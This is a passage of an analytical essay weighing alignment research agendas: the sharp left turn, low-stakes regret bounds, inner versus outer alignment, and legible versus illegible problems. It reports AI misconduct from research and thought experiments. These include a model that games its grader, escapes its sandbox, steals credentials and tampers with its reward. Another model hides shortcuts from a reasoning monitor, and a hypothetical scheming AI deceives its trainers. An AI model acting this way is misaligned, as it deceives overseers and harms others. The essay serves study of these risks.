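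The third way is to avoid the problem. Eric Drexler proposed dividing AI into many specialised services, none of which has long-term goals of its own. Soares expects the services to be either too weak to matter or capable enough that one of them contains the whole alignment problem. He still thinks it is good that some people are looking for a way to avoid it. If they found one, the original problem would no longer need solving, so nobody could reasonably complain that they hadn't solved it.

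Soares views interpretability much more favorably. He thinks it would solve the hard problem only if the tools still worked on difficult concepts after the turn, the AI happened to have a design that people could redirect, and the tools gave people enough understanding to do it. He doubts all three, but he wants people to put more effort into interpretability because better tools would help even if those conditions weren't met.

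Soares also praises John Wentworth's research on natural abstractions, the idea that very different minds will settle on many of the same concepts because of how the world is structured. He doesn't believe the idea's key hypothesis, but he approves of the research because it would solve a large part of the hard problem if it succeeded. So he will sometimes prefer a long shot at the hard problem to a likely success elsewhere, which makes sense only if success elsewhere is worth very little.

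### Which of the five claims Soares makes

Soares begins with several concessions. He says that solving the problem of the turn is "necessary but not sufficient", so his own favourite research would be open to the same objection as everyone else's. He endorses work on other real problems, and he rejects the idea that someone who works on the wrong problem deserves more blame than someone who does nothing. (He also warns that he is arguing with imaginary versions of most of these researchers. One reader thought he should have quoted what they had written.)

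Soares claims that the other plans are not sufficient, and that most of them matter less than work on the turn and do little to help solve it. He doesn't generally claim that they have no value. A reader asked whether he thought studying today's models was useless, as studying chimpanzees might be for predicting humans. Another commenter replied that this sounded too strong, and took Soares's view to be that current research hardly tries to understand even the chimpanzees and that there will be little time to study the humans.

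He comes closest to the dismissal in a footnote that sorts the plans. He writes that current interpretability and a project called concept extrapolation might make AI slightly safer if other research solves the core problem. Some of their value therefore depends on that solution, as it does when every part is needed. He puts nine or more other approaches, including Truthful AI and ELK, in a group that either assumes the problem away or hopes to avoid it.

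Much of the essay is about how researchers divide their effort. Soares doesn't think alignment is extraordinarily difficult, and he describes the likely outcome as "death by problem not assailed". He says that if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred fairly uncorrelated approaches to the hard problem, he would start to think the odds were favourable, even if he doubted each approach. Suppose each has a 2% chance of success and any one success is enough. The chance that at least one of n independent approaches succeeds is

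$$1 - 0.98^n$$

The chance that at least one approach succeeds is about 10% for five approaches, roughly the number Soares counted, and 87% for a hundred. In practice the approaches would share some assumptions, so they would fail together more often than the calculation assumes. But it shows how someone can be pessimistic about every project and still want many more of them. It is a reason for new researchers to choose the hard problem, but it doesn't make the other work worthless.

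### Whether the turn will happen

Several of the researchers Soares criticised replied that their plans don't address the sharp left turn because they don't expect one. Rohin Shah accepted that the plans he favours don't engage much with that scenario, and said he was trying to solve alignment in the worlds he does expect. Richard Ngo thought Soares's view was perhaps 20% likely to be right.

Which of two plans is better can depend on that number. Suppose an ordinary plan raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points if there is no turn and does nothing if there is one. A second plan raises it by 5 points if there is a turn and does nothing otherwise.

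| Chance of a sharp left turn | Gain from the ordinary plan | Gain from the plan for the turn |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 points | 1 point |
| 50% | 5 points | 2.5 points |
| 95% | 0.5 points | 4.75 points |

With these numbers, the second plan is better only if the chance of a turn is above two thirds. The charge of "assuming the problem away" is therefore serious if Soares is right about the turn but mild if Ngo is. If the chance is 20%, it would still be unwise for everyone to choose the ordinary plan, because that risk of disaster deserves some attention.

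Christiano argues against the turn in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky's long list of reasons to expect disaster. He sees no reason why developers would have to train an AI at a low level of intelligence and then rely on that training at a much higher one, since they can keep training it as it improves. He also thinks animal breeding is a better analogy for AI training than natural selection, because developers choose what to reward. He expects that humans bred for friendliness would be friendly across the present range of human behaviour, and that careful breeding might keep working far beyond that range.

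Soares's answer to the first point is that an AI may gain abilities by thinking and learning for itself between rounds of training. Christiano replied in the comments on Soares's essay that he had considered this, including the possibilities that an AI might search for plans internally, work out better ways to think, or create new algorithms with alignment problems of their own. He thought some of these were real problems but that none ruined his approach. He reasoned that if developers had succeeded so far, an AI choosing a new way to think would be trying to stay aligned. He asked Soares to describe what such an AI would be computing and why ELK would fail on it, because he found "capabilities well", Soares's term for what a system slides into, too vague to test a proposal against.

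### Whether evidence and useful tools arrive earlier

Christiano agrees with the pessimists that many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties. He also agrees that companies will probably be able to sell valuable AI without solving alignment, so the market won't force them to solve it in time. He accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he rejects the claim that they can't learn anything useful from experiments and failures before then, and he accuses Yudkowsky of confusing the two claims.

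Christiano gives the example of deception, which he points out researchers can study in advance. A deceptive AI might hide every other fault it has, which seems to make early evidence worthless. But if researchers solve deception, they can then see the other faults and work on those, and if they fail, they were going to lose anyway. A problem that hides others can therefore be the right place to start.

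One person who worked on the paper Truthful AI said it was never meant to solve the hard part of alignment, so they would accept criticism for choosing another problem but not for missing the point. They thought norms of truthfulness might help society handle AI, and the work might attract people who wouldn't otherwise think about alignment. They also expected some of its difficulties to overlap with those of the hard problem. They didn't yet see that problem clearly, and feared that tackling it directly would produce work they would later consider irrelevant. They compared their approach to the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck's image of a rising sea, which softens a nut's shell until it opens without a hammer.

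That is a reasonable bet, but it is easy to abuse because almost any research might help with something later. Someone who makes this defence should be able to say what they expect the work to contribute and roughly when they would give up on it.

Christiano's most general objection applies directly to the dismissal. He thinks Yudkowsky moves too quickly from the fact that a technique doesn't immediately solve a problem to pessimism about research on that technique. Future researchers will get to choose the details, and they need only one version that works. Write W(v) for "version v of the technique works". A critic who finds a flaw in today's version, v₁, has shown the first of these statements, but needs the second:

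$$\neg W(v_1) \qquad\qquad \text{for every } v,\ \neg W(v)$$

To get from one to the other, the critic has to explain why people won't be able to fix the flaw as they learn more.

### One bad story is enough

Christiano's own research method sounds harsher than anything in Soares's essay. As he described it in 2021, he proposes an alignment algorithm and then tries to think of any plausible story in which it fails. It fails if the AI deceives people and resists correction, or if the algorithm makes AI too expensive to compete. If he finds one, he rejects the algorithm and looks for another that can handle that story.

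Christiano starts with an AI that predicts video of what each plan would lead to and chooses the plans whose videos people rate highly. He then imagines how this could fail. The AI understands the world better than the raters do, and it finds a plan that quietly takes control of the cameras and shows everyone pleasant but false video. He doesn't know whether or when this would happen, but he sees no contradiction in the story, so he moves on.

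Next he gives the raters AI assistants who point out what they have missed. This fails if the AI knows about events off camera through a model of the world too complex for the assistants to examine. So he tries searching only for models of the world that people can understand. His first story of how this could fail involves an AI that simulates everything atom by atom and never needs the concepts people care about. That story turns out to be impossible, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer. But a less extreme version of the story is still possible, so he has to keep looking.

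This is a good way to search because thinking of a failure is much quicker than building a system and waiting for it to fail, and each story adds a case that the next algorithm has to handle. An algorithm that handled every story wouldn't depend on guessing correctly how neural networks turn out. Christiano put the chance of finding one at 25–50%. If the search failed, he hoped the stories would at least together explain why alignment is so hard. He also wanted other people to do experiments in the meantime, since he thought there was about an even chance that theory would produce no major insight.

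Wentworth objected that the hardest part of alignment may be finding a way to state the problem. If so, researchers who work only on failures they can describe will keep solving the wrong parts. Christiano answered that a story can be concrete without being formal, and that people make progress on vague problems by working on concrete ones. Wentworth also thought the method would miss dangers nobody had thought of. Christiano felt this was like telling a cryptographer to stop defending against a known attack because the real difficulty is that security is hard, though he admitted the comparison was unfair to Wentworth's view.

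But the rule would be a terrible measure of what a result is worth. It rules out a method that fails in 1% of plausible futures just as it rules out one that fails in 99%. It also rules out learning from human feedback at the first step, although Christiano helped develop that method and companies rely on it.

Computer scientists know this difference from studying the worst case. Quicksort, a popular method of putting a list in order, needs about 28 million comparisons on average for a million items, but about 500 billion in the worst case. Someone looking for a method with a guarantee should reject quicksort, but most programmers are right to use it because they can make the worst case extremely unlikely. Christiano makes the same distinction. He says his research deals with cases in which almost everything goes wrong, but that "you can get a lot of survival probability from easier worlds".

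### How to prove that one approach can't lead to another

A critic who says X will never help with Y could in principle prove it. Theoretical computer scientists have done something similar for the question of whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. Most experts believe the two are different, but nobody has proved it, and some of the best-known results explain why whole families of proof techniques can't settle the question.

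In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay imagined giving every computer an oracle, a box that instantly answers one kind of question. They found one oracle that makes P and NP equal, because it is so powerful that being handed a solution to check no longer helps. They designed another that makes P and NP different. It holds secret strings of n binary digits, and a computer may have to try up to 2ⁿ possibilities to find one, but can check the right string with a single question if it is given it.

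Many proof techniques known at the time work equally well with either box attached. Such a technique can't settle whether P equals NP, because it would give the same answer with both boxes, and one of those answers would be wrong.

The second barrier concerns circuits, networks of simple logical operations. By the late 1980s researchers had proved that certain restricted circuits can't compute certain functions unless the circuits are enormous. They hoped to extend this to all circuits, which would show that P and NP are different. In the 1990s Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich noticed that nearly all of these proofs relied on a property of functions with three features:

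- A reasonable share of all functions have it.
- A computer can check for it efficiently, given a table of the function's values.
- No function that a small circuit can compute has it.

If a property like this worked against all small circuits, it could distinguish truly random functions from the imitations cryptographers make with small circuits, which would break the cryptography. So if strong enough cryptography of this kind exists, as most experts assume, no proof of this type can succeed.

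Both results are much stronger than the observation that Y is hard and that nobody has reached it from X. Each defines a class of methods precisely and explains why every method in that class must fail. Neither rules out methods outside its class. In 1990 researchers proved a famous theorem about interactive proofs with a technique that the oracle barrier doesn't cover. The older results on restricted circuits still had value despite the second barrier, since other researchers had already used them to design algorithms that learn such circuits from examples.

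### Whether alignment has any barriers

Suppose an aligned AI and one that only pretends to be aligned behave identically in every situation the developers can create. Any test that looks only at behaviour in those situations must give both the same result. So no such test can prove that an AI is aligned, however many examples it uses.

This argument shows that behaviour can't guarantee that an AI is aligned, but behaviour can still be good evidence if AIs that pretend to be aligned are rare or make mistakes. The argument also doesn't apply to methods that look inside the AI.

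Those methods may face a barrier of their own. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, is trying to estimate, without waiting for examples, how often a model will cause a catastrophe. One of its researchers explains that most cryptographers believe programs can be scrambled in a way called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size do the same thing, nobody with realistic computing power could tell which of them a scrambled version came from. If a model's weights were scrambled like this, studying the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case.

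In response, ARC's researchers want to change their method by watching the model throughout training, recording each new structure as it appears, and using those records to improve their estimates. Nobody has shown that ordinary training scrambles weights in this way, so the obstacle may never arise in practice. It still illustrates how a barrier can help researchers decide which version of X to abandon and what to try next. The researcher acknowledges that the plan has large gaps. ARC has no fully understood example of turning structure into a better estimate, and the researcher writes that continued failure to find simple ones would be "a huge red flag".

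The sharp left turn is a forecast, not a barrier in this sense. Soares doesn't define a class of methods and prove that they must fail. He relies largely on one analogy and a general account of how intelligence works. The forecast could be right, and people can reasonably plan around it, but it can't show that today's research is unable to contribute to a solution.

### Whether AI could help with the harder research

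Hubinger's late-2025 essay on why alignment remains hard takes a position between Soares and the optimists. He uses a scale of difficulty from Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, which runs from trivial through building a steam engine and the Apollo programme to P versus NP and beyond. If developers only have to train away bad behaviour they can detect, Hubinger thinks the problem is at the easy end and that they can solve it. He thinks alignment could easily be as hard as Apollo, but is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP.

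People may not have to do all of this work themselves. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano predicts that AI will become useful for alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. It would help in small ways at first, by suggesting ideas, finding problems with them and proposing changes. He expects that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it could also greatly speed up alignment research. He grants that this doesn't remove the problem, since AI, like people, might fail to solve it.

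Faster research is only a partial answer to Soares. Work is easiest to speed up on failures that researchers can already measure, because they can see whether a change has helped. But he is worried about a failure that nobody can measure until after the turn. If his story is right, we should even expect scores on the measurable failures to improve.

Work on measurable failures might still lead to progress on harder problems. Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that developers should begin by automating research they can check with experiments or formal methods. They could then use a great deal of that research to help them safely automate conceptual research, which is harder to judge. This plan depends on somebody being able to tell good conceptual work from bad.

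## When alignment can be split into separate problems

Anyone who says that X is useless while Y remains has already assumed that X and Y are separate problems. Sometimes they aren't. A good way of dividing a large problem passes three tests:

1. People can solve each part without having solved the other.
2. The solutions still work when people put them together.
3. Together, the solutions are enough.

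Alignment can be usefully split into separate problems if people can work on each one independently, the solutions are compatible, and together they cover the whole problem. The same conditions apply when two translators divide a novel. Each can work without the other, but if one translates the hero's nickname as "Sparrow" and the other as "Shorty", the halves don't fit together, even though each reads well alone. And if both skip the preface, the publisher still doesn't have the whole book.

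These failures affect the dismissal in different ways. If nobody can solve X without solving Y, then "X is solved but Y remains" describes something that can't happen. If the solutions to X and Y don't fit together, people will have to redo some of the work on X once Y is solved, and a critic has good reason to value that work less. If the split leaves something out, the critic has found a further problem, Z, and the value of solving X depends on the chance of solving Z in the same way as it depends on the chance of solving Y.

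### Alignment when no single decision matters much

The most careful attempt to divide alignment is Christiano's, from 2021. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. A tidying robot that can misplace socks but can't sell the house is roughly in this position. The condition also requires that no AI system can quickly corrupt its own training or take resources away from people.

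Christiano thinks this setting isolates the problem of finding a good objective. Developers normally have to worry that a system trained in some houses will misbehave in others. When the stakes are low, they can let it misbehave for a while, rate what it did and retrain it, so the remaining problem is whether the ratings are right. If the robot throws a few pairs of shoes into the recycling, for example, developers can use the family's complaint as training data.

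He makes this precise with four quantities. Suppose a system makes a series of decisions.

- $T$ is the number of decisions.
- $U_t(y)$ is the expected value of everything that happens if the system outputs $y$ at decision $t$ and then behaves in an aligned way at every later decision.
- $\rho$ is the most that any one output can change that value.
- $k$ is the delay in retraining. Developers can train on everything up to decision $t$ in time for decision $t+k$.

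The aim is for the total value to fall short of what an aligned system would achieve by at most a constant times $\rho k\sqrt{T}$.

The argument that a good objective is enough takes $k=1$ for simplicity. Write $y_t$ for what the system really does at decision $t$ and $y^*_t$ for what an aligned system would do. Because $U_t$ assumes aligned behaviour from the next decision onwards, on average

$$U_{t+1}(y^*_{t+1}) = U_t(y_t)$$

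The total shortfall is the value of being aligned from the start minus the value the system really achieves. If we add up the losses from each decision, everything in between cancels:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[U_t(y^*_t)-U_t(y_t)\right] = U_1(y^*_1)-U_T(y_T)$$

The total value lost over a series of decisions is the sum of the losses from each one, which mathematicians call a telescoping sum. For example, suppose an aligned robot would achieve 100 units of value over three decisions. The real robot's first decision lowers the achievable value to 98, its second leaves it there, and its third lowers it to 93. The total shortfall of 7 is the sum of the separate losses of 2, 0 and 5. Developers can therefore treat a long future as a series of single decisions and train the system on each one.

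### Where the square root comes from

So far, the shortfall could still be as large as $\rho T$, if every decision were as bad as possible. Getting it down to a multiple of $\sqrt{T}$ takes a standard result about learning from a stream of data. After each decision, training moves the system's internal numbers, $w_t$, a small step of size $\eta$ down the slope of the loss, $g_t$, where the loss measures how bad the decision was. Suppose the numbers start within a distance $D$ of an aligned system's numbers, $w^*$, and the slope is never steeper than $G$. Each step changes the squared distance to $w^*$ as follows:

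$$\|w_{t+1}-w^*\|^2 \le \|w_t-w^*\|^2 - 2\eta\, g_t\cdot(w_t-w^*) + \eta^2G^2$$

Adding this up over all $T$ decisions, and using the fact that a squared distance can't be negative, gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t\cdot(w_t-w^*) \le \frac{D^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta G^2T}{2}$$

The right-hand side has a minimum of $DG\sqrt{T}$, at $\eta = D/(G\sqrt{T})$. The slope can be steeper when decisions matter more, which introduces $\rho$, and slower retraining adds the factor $k$.

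This bounds a sum of slopes, but developers care about the sum of losses. A convex (bowl-shaped) loss never falls below its tangent, so the extra loss at each decision is at most $g_t\cdot(w_t-w^*)$, and the same bound applies to the total extra loss. This step fails for neural networks because their losses aren't convex.

Christiano acknowledges the gap and gives a partly heuristic answer. He argues that if training can't find the best possible network, that should limit misaligned systems as well as aligned ones. Any satisfactory alignment method must also come with an explanation of why an aligned network isn't much harder to find than a misaligned one, which is most of what the argument requires. He said the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with this, and that he would change his mind if other experiments weren't.

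The bound is easier to judge with numbers in it. These ignore the constant and assume 10,000 decisions:

| Most that one decision can cost (ρ) | Delay in decisions (k) | Bound on the total shortfall | Average per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 100 |

In the first row, the system does almost as well as an aligned one. In the last row, a single decision can lose 10,000 units. If that is everything people have, the system could lose it all on the first day and still be well within the bound, so the guarantee offers no protection. It offers none in the middle row either, because 10,000 decisions that lose at most 1 unit each can't lose more than 10,000 units in total. Retraining a hundred times faster therefore improves the guarantee as much as making each decision a hundred times less dangerous.

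### How well the low-stakes division does

Researchers can work on the low-stakes problem without solving the rest of alignment, and it is still a serious problem. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. An AI could still ruin such a world if people didn't understand the effects of those steps. One reader's later claim that existing techniques solve the problem seems premature, because retraining corrects only the mistakes somebody recognises, and developers still have no general way to judge work too complicated for people to check.

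The other part, which Christiano calls handling catastrophes, is harder to assess because he says he doesn't know quite how to define it. Until somebody does, nobody can show that solutions to the two parts would work together or be enough. He expected the parts to be connected, though. Training a system never to behave disastrously requires a definition of disastrous behaviour, which he thought would resemble a good objective. He also thought both parts would require finding out what a model knows. If he is right, progress on the low-stakes problem makes handling catastrophes easier, so it is worth more than if the two were independent.

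Rohin Shah adds that the real world is always high-stakes. The low-stakes problem is therefore only part of alignment, and developers cannot assume that the stakes will be low for the system they are about to release.

### A division that is provably right until something is slightly wrong

Control engineering has a much stronger result, called the separation principle. Suppose a drone has to hover at a fixed height in gusty wind, using noisy sensors. An estimator calculates the drone's height and speed from the sensor readings, and a controller uses those estimates to set the motor power. Engineers can design the best controller as if the height and speed were known exactly, design the best estimator without knowing what the controller will do, and then connect the two. Under certain conditions, the combination is the best possible design.

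The conditions are that the system is linear, the noise follows a bell curve, and the cost adds up squared errors and squared control effort. Write $x$ for the true state, $\hat{x}$ for the estimate and $u$ for the control. Leaving out the noise, the system follows $\dot{x} = Ax + Bu$, where the dot means rate of change, and the sensors measure $Cx$. The estimator runs a copy of the same equation and corrects it by $L$ times the difference between the real and the predicted measurements. The estimation error, $e = x-\hat{x}$, then obeys

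$$\dot{e} = (A-LC)e$$

The control cancels out of the estimation error because it moves the drone and the estimator's copy by the same amount. Nothing the controller does can make the estimate worse, so engineers can design the controller and the estimator separately.

But real motors are never exactly as strong as the engineer's model assumes. If a controller of this kind knows the true state, it keeps the drone stable even when the motors have only half their expected strength, or respond late by up to a sixth of a cycle. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) proved that there is no such guarantee when the controller has to rely on an estimator, a combination engineers call LQG.

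The equation for the error shows what goes wrong. If the motors are $m$ times as strong as the model assumes, the error obeys

$$\dot{e} = (A-LC)e + (m-1)Bu$$

When $m$ is exactly 1, the new term vanishes. Otherwise the controller's actions disturb the estimate, and the estimate determines the controller's next actions.

Doyle's counterexample has only two state variables, one control and one measurement. Its designer chooses a number $q$ for how heavily the cost penalises errors, and $\sigma$ is the strength of the outside disturbances. With $f = 2+\sqrt{4+q}$ and $d = 2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}$, the system can be stable only if

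$$1-\frac{d+f-4}{2df} \;<\; m \;<\; 1+\frac{1}{df}$$

Both limits approach 1 as $q$ and $\sigma$ grow. When both equal 1, the system becomes unstable if the motors are 5.6% stronger than expected. When both equal 100, 0.7% is enough, and at 10,000, 0.01% is enough. Doyle noted that engineers had often increased $q$ and $\sigma$ because they believed this made their systems less sensitive to such errors.

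This division passes all three tests if the goal is the best average performance with a perfect model, but not if the design must also tolerate small errors in the model. Engineers still considered estimators useful. Doyle advised them to check the margins of each complete design, and suggested designing the estimator as if there were extra noise, which gives up a little performance in the hope of making the whole system more robust.

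RLHF has a similar structure, with the reward model as the estimator and the chatbot as the controller. As training changes the chatbot's outputs, the reward model scores text that is less and less like the text it was trained on. Its errors then affect further training. Good test results for each part alone therefore aren't enough to show that the combined system works, and developers have no theorem that justifies treating the parts separately, even in an ideal case.

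### Sorting failures into outer and inner

The usual division into outer and inner alignment is less precise than either of these. In 2023, Shah described a short quiz he had given to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. In one question, an AI proposes changes to a company's software. During training, programmers reward it for useful changes, and they judge every change correctly. After release, the AI builds farms in which captive humans spend all day approving useless changes. Most of the researchers called this outer misalignment.

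Another question used the same story but added that the AI had noticed it was in training and wrote useful changes to trick people while already planning the farms. Almost everyone called this inner misalignment. But the longer story only adds information to the shorter one, so if the longer one is clearly inner misalignment, the shorter one can't clearly be outer misalignment.

Shah considered several ways to make the categories precise. One was to compare the AI's behaviour with the objective its developers had in mind, but nobody gave rewards on the human farms, so this requires deciding what the rewards would have been. If the objective is "changes a programmer judges useful", the AI failed to learn it, but if it is "changes a programmer accepts", the AI learned it perfectly. A reader added that rewards nobody gave can't have affected the AI, so they are a strange basis for classifying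 failures.

We could also ask whether the feedback during training was good. If good feedback means rewarding useful changes, the feedback was good and both stories are about inner misalignment. If good feedback means rewarding useful changes only when they are made for the right reasons, the programmers were wrong to reward the scheming AI, and the longer story is about outer misalignment.

In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Richard Ngo proposes asking whether the main cause of a failure was incorrect rewards or the learning algorithm's bias toward some solutions. Shah thinks this helps, but many failures have no single main cause.

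He concludes that people should mostly stop classifying failures as inner or outer misalignment, although a few simple cases are clear. He finds the distinction more useful for organising a plan. Developers would decide what counts as good feedback, build a process that gives it, and then look for situations in which the AI would still behave badly. In such a plan, checking an AI's thinking for deception might belong with the feedback, although most people would call it work on inner alignment. *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* also attributes the confusion to people using the terms in two reasonable ways, for two kinds of threat and for two conditions that would together be enough for one type of plan.

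Christiano had similar doubts when he chose to work on low stakes instead of outer alignment. He said that if he had assumed that a system with a good objective would generalise correctly, he might have ignored how systems generalise from questions people can check to questions they can't, which he regards as a core difficulty. If he had assumed that systems try to achieve a low training loss, he might have relied on rewarding them for very long-term predictions, which he considers a dead end. In both cases, his solution to one part of the problem would have depended on a false assumption about the other.

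The criticism that a method solves outer alignment but leaves inner alignment open depends on where the critic draws the boundary between the two. Someone else might draw it so that the method partly solves both problems, or solves neither.

### Two halves that may be harder than the whole

Turner (2022), in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, objects to a common plan for alignment. Developers first write an objective that captures what people want so well that a very clever system could safely maximise it. They then train a system on it to make the system care only about that objective. Turner thinks each step might be harder than alignment itself.

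It may seem impossible for half of a problem to be harder than the whole. But someone could cross a lake by draining it and then walking to the other side. Draining the lake is much harder than crossing it, because a boat would do. In the same way, outer and inner alignment might together be enough for a safe AI without being necessary. If S stands for a safe AI, all that follows is

$$P(S) \ge P(X \land Y)$$

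and the chance of getting a safe AI somehow could be higher than the chance of solving X or the chance of solving Y.

Turner objects to the first half, arguing that a system that cares only about the rating of its plans will look for plans that trick the rater. He is 95% confident that any such objective would have high-scoring inputs unrelated to what people wanted. He says someone who wants diamonds should build an AI that cares about diamonds, not about ratings of diamond-making plans. To him, the usual approach is like creating a superintelligent sociopath who wants only to make toasters, then arranging the world so that the only way to make toasters is to make diamonds.

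He also points out that researchers have found no safe objective even for making diamonds or copying a single strawberry. Since simple goals have proved as troublesome as complicated ones, he suspects the difficulty comes from writing a score that nobody can game.

Turner thinks developers don't need a reward function that represents the goal they want a network to learn, because rewards are a tool for shaping the network. For example, someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may start by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws, although lifted paws aren't the goal.

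Turner offers people as evidence against the second half. The brain has a reward system that reinforces some behaviour, but people don't devote their lives to triggering it. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends, for example, isn't seeking that reward. Turner also cites a 1986 medical report about a woman who had an electrode in her brain to relieve chronic pain. Pressing a button to stimulate it felt extremely good, and over two years she neglected her family and hygiene to keep doing so. So the brain's rewards would be a terrible objective to maximise, and human values exist only because people learned to care about other things, which is a failure of inner alignment by the usual definition. Turner counts this as about one bit of evidence against the usual approach, enough to double the odds against it.

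One good reply is that Hubinger, who helped to introduce the terms, now means something less demanding by them. If developers reward an AI for reaching gold coins in a maze, the objective describes the goal well enough, even if a fake video could fool the person giving the rewards. The AI may just learn to care about gold coins. Turner objects much less to this version. But in a dialogue that Hubinger approved as a reasonable account of his view, the character representing him adds that developers would probably need more feedback in practice, to rule out silver coins and perhaps to discourage deception. The simulated hand that only appeared to grasp an object shows why, since its raters' mistake changed what it learned.

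Christiano, commenting on a draft, also said that the reward has to match what people want only in situations the system can reach, and only closely enough that the system can't predict where the two differ. That is still difficult, but it doesn't require a correct score for every imaginable plan.

A more basic reply is that splitting alignment into separate problems is foolish only if someone has a better approach. Developers can choose a reward function directly, but nobody can reliably predict what values a network will learn from a given series of rewards. Turner agrees that predicting those values is the main unsolved problem, but says he can fairly criticise the split without having a replacement. He also said he would become more pessimistic if his own approach produced no experimentally confirmed insights within about a year.

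Turner also expected that trained systems probably wouldn't mainly pursue reward, but later evidence supports this less well. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that several leading models, at intermediate stages of training, reasoned explicitly about what their grader would reward without being specially prompted to. Such a model might pursue approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal. This is consistent with the comparison to a chisel, because training that rewards pleasing a grader could easily produce that habit.

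If Turner is right, the dismissal's first premise is false, because a safe AI doesn't need both a perfect objective and a system devoted to it. But work on perfect objectives would then be part of an unnecessary plan. Reward learning would still be useful because, as Turner accepts, rewarding an AI for good behaviour and penalising it for bad behaviour probably helps to give it better values, even when the rewards are imperfect.

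### When cheating in training spreads

Recent experiments show that errors in the objective can affect much more than the tasks where they occur. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained a large model on 80 of the company's real training environments that they knew contained loopholes. They wanted to see what might have happened if Anthropic had not worked hard to prevent cheating.

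The model learned to cheat and also did worse things that its training tasks had not involved. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole passwords and other credentials, and attacked other organisations' computers to get an answer key, even after describing the computers as real. It was willing to tamper with its own reward, and it gave advice on making biological weapons when it thought a grader wanted this. Before this training, the model never carried out unauthorised attacks.

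The model appeared aligned when a test had no obvious grader, or no way to earn a high score by misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself, sabotage research or earn rewards beyond the current task. That makes it less dangerous than a system with long-term plans, but its misalignment is also harder to detect, since ordinary alignment tests showed little wrong.

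Loopholes in the scoring are an outer alignment problem, but here they changed what the model pursued in new situations, which is an inner alignment problem. A company therefore can't treat faulty scoring as a minor issue to fix after somebody has solved inner alignment. The experiment also makes work on better objectives look more valuable, because closing a loophole may prevent bad behaviour that nobody would have connected with it. It also raises a difficulty for the low-stakes division, which relies on an AI being unable to do anything drastic before its developers retrain it, because a bad enough objective may produce a model that attacks computers to get a better score.

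The remedies Qi and colleagues suggest span the division between outer and inner alignment. Searching training environments for loopholes improves the objective, and reading training records catches cheating that gets through. They also recommend inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting loopholes is acceptable. The model may still cheat, but it has less reason to learn that it is the kind of system that breaks rules. This method leaves the faulty objective in place and tries to keep its effects from spreading to the model's other behavior, so a researcher who worked only on outer or only on inner alignment might never think of it.

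### When a penalty reaches the model's reasoning

Google found a connection between two other parts of a safety plan: penalising bad behaviour and reading a model's written reasoning to detect it. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well as its answers. The model's use of words related to cheating fell by 61% during training, so anyone who judged it by its reasoning would have thought the penalty was working well.

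But features of the answers that suggest cheating became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those features, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46.

In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, talk of cheating stayed roughly constant. That is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence, though the run was small and Google did not use it for any released model.

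A penalty for cheating and a monitor that reads a model's reasoning are both sensible, and a team could develop and test each without the other. They stop working together if the penalty can act on the text the monitor reads. Google's comparison suggests that keeping the reasoning out of the penalty's reach would make the two problems separate again. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the accident, in which a mistake in the training setup broke this separation, as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The accident also shows that maintaining the separation takes continual effort.

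It would help to know about such connections before training a large model. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and reports tests of it on several kinds of training. A developer could use such measurements to check whether a fix for cheating also changed how openly the model reasoned. If it did, the developer would need to work on both together.

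## When solving one problem makes things worse

Solving part of a problem can leave people in more danger than before. Giving HIV patients one drug at a time bred virus that later drugs couldn't control, and some people fear that an AI with nearly the right values would be worse than one with entirely wrong ones. In both cases the partial solution does the damage directly. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, worries more generally that people may respond to good safety research by releasing dangerous AI sooner. If they do, some of that research would be worse than the dismissal claims, because it would increase the danger.

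Wei Dai made the argument in November 2025, in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*. It goes roughly like this:

1. Company leaders and governments probably won't deploy an AI, or allow others to, while they can see an unsolved safety problem. Wei Dai calls such problems legible.
2. Other problems are illegible, meaning obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. Leaders may well deploy an AI before anyone has solved these.
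3. Solving a legible problem therefore brings deployment forward.
4. Earlier deployment leaves less time to solve the illegible problems.
5. So, for preventing catastrophe, work on legible problems has low or even negative value.

One of his examples of a legible problem is an AI that helps terrorists build bioweapons on demand. He was reluctant to give examples of illegible ones because he thought most readers would fail to understand them or decide they weren't real. He later published a list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, which includes AI manipulating people, people's values changing for the worse when AI gives them great power, and AI systems that are bad at philosophy. In a comment on that post, he says that alignment work at AI companies is almost by definition work on legible problems, though he allows for exceptions.

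Wei Dai wants researchers to make illegible problems legible rather than stop working. He considers this "almost as good as solving" the problems, since leaders would then wait for a solution. It might be even better to convince leaders that there are probably serious problems that neither they nor their advisers can see.

### Two years sooner

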